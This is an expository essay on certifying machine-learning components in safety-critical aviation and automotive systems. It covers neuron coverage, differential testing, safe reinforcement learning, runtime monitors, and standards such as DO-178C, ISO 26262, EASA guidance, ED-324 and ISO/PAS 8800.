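On the literal reading, each new test adds a condition that a neuron must meet to count as covered. Adding tests can therefore never raise coverage, and engineers could get a higher score by testing less.

The error comes from the original paper. Pei and colleagues print the same "for all", but they also refer to the number of "unique activated neurons", and their algorithm tracks which neurons have been activated and looks for one that hasn't. This makes sense only if one test is enough to cover a neuron. *RobOT* (2021) gives the definition in that form. Changing "for all x" to "for some x" corrects the formula.

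Even the correct version of neuron coverage is a weak measure. Tambon and colleagues note that tests can easily reach high coverage without showing that a network is resilient, partly because the measure does not account for how strongly neurons fire or in what combinations. Researchers have proposed finer criteria. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes one family that adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as the conditions.

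In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage and found that these exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some classes over others. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) likewise concludes that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method is effective. So a certifier has little reason to accept a coverage percentage as evidence of safety, though low coverage can still show that a test set is narrow.

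### Testing without a correct answer

A tester also needs to know what the right output is. People can label a few thousand images, but not every image a program generates. Differential testing avoids the need for labels by giving the same input to several systems built for the same task. If their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle, and software engineers already used it on ordinary programs.

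Pei and colleagues search for disagreements directly. They start with an input that all the networks assign to class c, pick one network j, and change the input to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

where F(x)[c] is a network's probability for class c. The first two terms keep the other networks on the original answer while pushing network j away from it. The last term activates a neuron n that no test has reached yet, and the λs set the balance. The search follows the gradient, as an adversarial attack does, but it can make visible changes, such as darkening the whole picture, because nobody has to label the result.

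Tests on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left in a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is likely if they learned from the same flawed data. Zhang and Li found nobody addressing this common-cause problem. Some researchers also use disagreement during operation, by running several networks and rejecting an input when there is no clear majority. They then have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, since a stricter rule lets fewer errors through but rejects more correct answers.

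### Data quality

Since a network learns its behaviour from data, an assessor might want to examine the data as well as the model. Tambon and colleagues treat examining the data as a branch of testing and found few papers on it. One group of researchers proposed quality criteria for image classifiers, and another measured whether a model confuses certain classes or treats them unequally. A third estimated how reliably a test procedure detects serious defects.

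Other work under this heading is about choosing tests. DeepGini ranks unlabelled inputs by how likely the model is to misclassify them, so that people can label the most useful ones first. Its score is 1 − Σpᵢ², where the pᵢ are the class probabilities. A prediction split evenly between two classes scores 0.5, while one split 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.18. This ranking saves labelling effort but puts confident mistakes, the most dangerous kind, at the bottom of the list.

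An assessor cannot tell from any of this whether a dataset is good enough. Tambon et al. write that it is unclear what counts as "good data" or which metrics would measure it, partly because quality depends on use. A million sharp, correctly labelled images of sunny motorways may be good data for a motorway assistant in a dry country but poor data for a city bus in Montréal. To measure what a dataset leaves out, engineers would need a description of everything the system might encounter, which they usually lack.

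### Safe reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of a fixed dataset. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

An agent can earn a high expected reward while behaving dangerously. Suppose a driving agent gains one point per trip by squeezing into small gaps, and this causes a crash on one trip in 1,000. If the penalty for a crash is 500 points, the agent loses only half a point per trip on average, so training favours squeezing in. Developers could raise the penalty, but that still wouldn't guarantee a limit on how often the agent crashes.

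One remedy is to add a safety layer after the policy to correct or block dangerous actions. In an experiment that Tambon and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to merge into a lane among several other vehicles. An optimiser then adjusted its planned actions, and a final check looked for collisions. In simulation, the collision rate fell to almost zero over the period that the system planned ahead. The researchers did not compare the method with alternatives or test it on data from real traffic. Some safety layers are neural networks that predict accidents, and Tambon and colleagues warn against relying on those because they need the same assurance as the agent.

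Another approach makes the agent more careful when it is uncertain. For a system that avoids pedestrians, researchers trained several networks to predict the probability of a collision and used the variation among their predictions to measure uncertainty. The controller kept further away from pedestrians who moved in unfamiliar ways. But uncertainty estimates that work in one situation may fail in another, so Tambon and colleagues recommend testing such methods in many scenarios.

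Control theory can guarantee that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces V, the system is stable and approaches the target. For example, if a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. Because V never increases, a drone that enters a region such as V < 4 stays there.

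Barrier functions keep a system away from forbidden states. In the form the review describes, the function is a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches the boundary of those states. If a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the one in front, the penalty could be 1/(d − 5), where d is the gap in metres. The penalty rises from 0.1 at 15 metres to 10 at 5.1 metres. A controller that keeps it finite never reaches the 5-metre boundary.

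In 2022, Tambon and colleagues judged that researchers had mostly shown such guarantees on toy problems or simple control tasks. Their examples include a stirred chemical tank and a simulated car on a narrow road.

Results from the 2026 verification competition suggest that the tools have improved more than the realism of the problems. One benchmark tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases for a network that controls a four-rotor drone. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, with a time limit of about half a minute per question. Another benchmark tests whether a learned safety certificate holds in every state of a bounded space, rather than only near chosen examples. Three tools settled all 12 cases and found half of the certificates invalid.

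These systems have at most six state variables. The quadrotor moves in two dimensions, and its physics comes from a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A proof about that model covers a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the model and the drone, including the effects of wind and sensor errors.

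## Direct certification and the gaps against aviation and automotive standards

A proof about a simplified drone covers one property of one model, but an assessor has to decide whether all the evidence together justifies putting a system into service. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* reviews 217 papers, of which only 14, or about 6%, propose a process for making that decision.

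### Structured safety arguments

Several of the 14 papers use goal structuring notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. The top claim might be "the car does not hit pedestrians at crossings in daylight". Engineers split this into smaller claims, such as that the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres, that the car can stop within 40 metres, and that it detects when daylight is fading. They continue until they can attach evidence to each claim. Brake tests would support the claim about stopping, but the claim about the detector would need most of the techniques in the review, and the evidence might still be too weak.

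The tree makes a missing piece of evidence easy to spot, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough. Fujino, Kobayashi and Shirasaka (2019) add structure by dividing the argument into layers. One layer lists the system's states, such as normal and emergency, and specifies what to do in each. Tambon and colleagues think such methods clarify what people want from a system but remain very high-level.

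The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar alternative to DO-178C, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant has to show that the intended behaviour is correct and complete, that the implementation matches it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. This avoids the demand for traceable code. But there is no checklist of criteria, so the approach is hard to enforce, and Tambon et al. saw no sign of wide adoption. It also requires a complete description of the intended behaviour, which perception tasks lack.

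### Adapting ISO 26262

Another of the 14 papers describes the obstacles to applying ISO 26262 to learned software, mainly that training data does not fully specify what the system should do and that engineers cannot interpret the resulting model. The paper recommends checking how well the training data covers the situations the car will meet. It also advises against end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

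ISO 26262 assumes stable components, whereas a network's weights depend on the training run and the training set. Retraining an end-to-end network may change the whole car's behaviour. If a network only detects objects and hand-written code decides when to brake, retraining leaves the braking code untouched. The existing tests of that code remain valid as long as the new detector's errors stay within the limits the code was designed for.

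Heinzmann and colleagues (2019) cover a smaller part of ISO 26262. They write safety constraints from expert knowledge or statistics, give each one a severity level, and look for violations in simulation. The results could be used in the risk assessment that the standard requires, though only for hazards that someone has already identified.

### Certifying a monitor in place of the network

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues (2020) propose an architecture in which a runtime monitor checks the network and switches control to a fallback when something goes wrong. They argue that only this recovery system, and not the network, then needs certification. Cofer and colleagues (2020) use a similar design for a learned system that taxis an aircraft. They base it on ASTM F3269-17, a standard for keeping complex functions within safe bounds.

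Tambon and colleagues add the condition that the monitor must be easier to certify than the network. Whether it is easier depends on what the monitor has to measure.

Taxiing is a favourable case. Suppose a network steers by camera at 10 metres per second, and the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. A separate positioning system measures how far off it is. When the monitor triggers, the aircraft takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops after

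0.5 × 10 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 30 metres

If its heading is at most 5 degrees off, it drifts another 30 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 metres sideways while stopping. The monitor must therefore trigger no later than 5.4 metres from the centreline. Engineers can write that rule in a few lines of code, trace those lines to a requirement and test them to the DO-178C standard, however complicated the network is.

A monitor for missed pedestrians is much harder to build. To detect that the network has missed someone, the monitor must itself detect that person, a task that nobody could specify. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could flag unfamiliar images instead, but no detector in the review has a bound on how many unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts.

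It would take a very long time to show by tests alone that such a monitor works. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the target is one uncaught error in 10 million hours. The monitor can then miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. If it catches all n errors in a test, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Engineers would therefore need to see it catch about 30,000 dangerous errors without a miss, which would take about 30 million hours of driving at the natural error rate. They could produce errors faster in simulation, but would then have to show that the simulated errors resemble real ones.

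A cruder monitor may be a reasonable compromise. A laser scanner that stops the car for any solid object in its path doesn't need to distinguish people from other objects. But it may also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous in itself.

The fallback needs the same scrutiny, because a taxiing aircraft can simply stop, but an aircraft about to land needs a fallback that can fly it. The review's condition should therefore apply to the monitor, its sensors and the fallback together. Biondi and colleagues' argument holds only when engineers can measure the safe limits without the network, which they can't do for most of the tasks people want camera networks to perform.

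### Three mismatches with existing standards

Tambon and colleagues organise their findings by property, such as robustness or explainability, rather than by the clauses of a standard. An applicant therefore cannot use the review to work out what share of DO-178C a given set of techniques would satisfy. Zhang and Li's mapping onto IEC 61508-3 comes closer to a clause-by-clause analysis. Tambon and colleagues do identify a specific problem with each of the three main standards.

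The problem with meeting DO-178C is test coverage. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage and several criteria related to MC/DC, but none has become the accepted equivalent. Tambon et al. note that most of these testing methods rest on empirical or ad-hoc observations.

Retraining makes ISO 26262 difficult to apply. When engineers correct a line of ordinary code, they can trace which requirements and tests it affects. When they retrain a detector because it missed cyclists at dusk, every weight may change, so they also have to recheck that it detects pedestrians at noon. Freezing the weights keeps the network stable between updates but doesn't remove the need to retest it after each one.

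SOTIF fits learned software better, because a network can work exactly as trained and still not do what its developers intended. But Tambon et al. found no strict criteria in it for out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples or uncertainty. For example, the standard requires developers to make unknown unsafe scenarios rarer, but it sets no limit on how many unfamiliar inputs a detector may let through.

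### What the 217 papers studied

Nearly three quarters of the papers deal with neural networks, and just over 12% with reinforcement learning. Tambon and colleagues recommend more work on random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which often do as well as deep networks on tabular data. That is sensible advice for tasks such as predicting when a part will wear out, where a developer may not need a neural network.

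Only about a fifth of the datasets relate directly to aviation or driving. The review's selection rules allowed for this. The most common datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet, which are convenient for trying out an idea. An MNIST image has 784 values, while a typical ImageNet image has 196,608, about 250 times as many, so a method that is fast on digits may be impractical on photographs. Many aviation researchers share ACAS Xu as a test case, but driving has no equivalent, so driving results from different teams are hard to compare.

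About 60% of the papers come from universities alone, about 32% from universities and companies together, and about 8% from companies alone. Tambon et al. would like more joint work, mainly because companies have realistic data.

### Guarantees and combinations

Tambon and colleagues want OOD detection, uncertainty, explainability and testing to have guarantees as rigorous as those for robustness. The first obstacle for OOD detection is the lack of a precise definition. Researchers use the term loosely for anything sufficiently different from the training data, and nobody can prove a bound over an undefined set. Conformal prediction now gives a bound on errors, but only while conditions resemble the calibration data.

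Explanations and uncertainty estimates have no true answer to compare with, so guaranteeing them may be impossible. Tambon et al. suggest using agreement between independent methods as a substitute, as in differential testing, although this would again miss mistakes that the methods share.

They also want researchers to study the properties together. In one paper they reviewed, researchers added adversarial changes to OOD images and fooled both the detectors for unfamiliar inputs and those for attacks. Safeguards that pass separate tests can therefore fail together. Robust networks, meanwhile, might produce clearer saliency maps because tiny changes no longer affect them, but they also tend to need more capacity, which makes them harder to interpret. Developers can train a network for robustness, aleatoric uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty at once, but Tambon and colleagues found no study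 of how all three training methods interact.

In later work, Christensen and colleagues, who corrected collision-avoidance networks with a lookup table, credit a systematic review with the conclusion that no single method suffices at all criticality levels. If they mean this review, their claim goes beyond its text. Tambon et al. call for combined studies and say that the properties should work together, but they never compare methods across criticality levels.

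### Aviation rules since the review

When Tambon and colleagues wrote their review, no published standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. Two aviation efforts, one by a regulator and one by industry, have since made progress.

The regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published a first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021 and a second issue in March 2024. The second issue covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). EASA wrote that its objectives were usable but did "not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

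EASA then moved to formal rulemaking. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a common framework that could later extend to all of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet issued its responses in September.

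A second proposal would connect this framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would come in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking plan, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend, from pilot licensing to drones. Until EASA makes those changes, a company can read the general requirements but cannot see exactly how they fit into the approval of its own product.

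EASA also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. The earlier issues did not cover the review's category of safe reinforcement learning. The third issue is still proposed guidance, not a rule.

The industry effort is a single standard with two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, set up a joint committee for it in 2019. The target date has moved repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to work through. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft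 due on 31 December 2026.

The August 2025 draft standard applies only to supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. In aircraft, it applies only up to design assurance level C, the middle of five levels of severity, with A the most severe. It therefore excludes any learned component that the hazard assessment places above C, including one that could cause a crash by itself. A certified monitor may be an attractive way to keep the network's own level low.

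Within that scope, the draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which developers assure as a unit. The rest of the aircraft stays under existing standards. This resembles the advice against end-to-end systems, since it separates the learned part from the rest of the system.

EASA (2026), in a summary of its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators, and the 2025 presentation of ED-324 describe what developers should show. Neither attaches a number to any of the gaps in the review:

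| Gap | What developers should do | Measurable criterion given |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage testing for networks | Verify that the model performs its function, generalises and is robust | None |
| Changing weights | Allow no learning in service (ED-324) and control later changes (EASA) | A yes-or-no rule for learning in service, none for retraining |
| OOD inputs | Define the operating conditions, use representative data and watch for drift | None |
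| Adversarial examples | Test robustness and manage cyber threats; ED-324 leaves security to a separate report | None |
| Uncertainty | Explain the system's limits to its users | None |

The lack of numbers is partly deliberate. SAE International and EUROCAE describe ED-324 as based on objectives, with performance thresholds that depend on the system. A single error limit would hardly suit both a runway detector and a tool that schedules maintenance. The applicant and the authority therefore have to agree on a limit for each system, and the research gives them little help in choosing it.

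Developers also have to turn the objectives into engineering tasks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from assumptions about operations to evidence about a network. For example, if an aircraft may land in light rain, someone has to decide which kinds of rain the training images must show and how many images are enough. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

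### Road-vehicle standards since the review

Road vehicles got a published document sooner, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) released ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and SOTIF to learned components and covers their whole life, from safety requirements and data to testing and monitoring on the road. The developer has to assemble the results into an assurance argument, much as proposed in the papers on GSN.

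ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subjects that Tambon and colleagues found missing from SOTIF, but it only sets objectives for them. It sets no universal limit on missed OOD inputs, no radius within which a network must resist adversarial changes, and no maximum calibration error. It also doesn't adopt any form of neuron coverage as the counterpart of MC/DC. Developers choose and justify the measures and targets for their own system. When retraining changes the system, they have to reconsider the safety argument, but there is no fixed threshold for how much change is acceptable.

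The review also mentioned ISO/IEC TR 5469, then in development, as a possible improvement. ISO and IEC published it in January 2024. It covers functional safety and AI across industries and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II requires additional properties and methods, which developers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The document also grades how a system uses AI, since a network that controls the brakes needs more assurance than one that only helps engineers during development.

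This classification is useful for deciding whether to attempt a project, but a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

### One partner at a time

Tambon and colleagues advised researchers to adapt their methods to the constraints of individual industrial partners in the short term, which they considered more realistic than developing uniform standards. They named DEEL, the programme that funded their review, as a model. They therefore had an interest in that recommendation, but the delay to ED-324 supports it, since its committee first met seven years ago and companies still have no finished text to follow.

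In its 2024 concept paper, EASA similarly tries out its guidance on a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA can also apply the paper to a single certification project before general rules exist. Projects like these show which objectives engineers can meet in practice, which a committee would struggle to find out by discussion.

Criteria agreed in a partnership with one company may not suit another, and outsiders may be unable to compare the results. A company that helps write the test for its own product also has a reason to prefer a test that the product passes. Partnerships are a good way to find out what error rate a runway detector can achieve and what it costs to measure, but someone other than the partners should decide what rate is acceptable and publish it before the next company applies.
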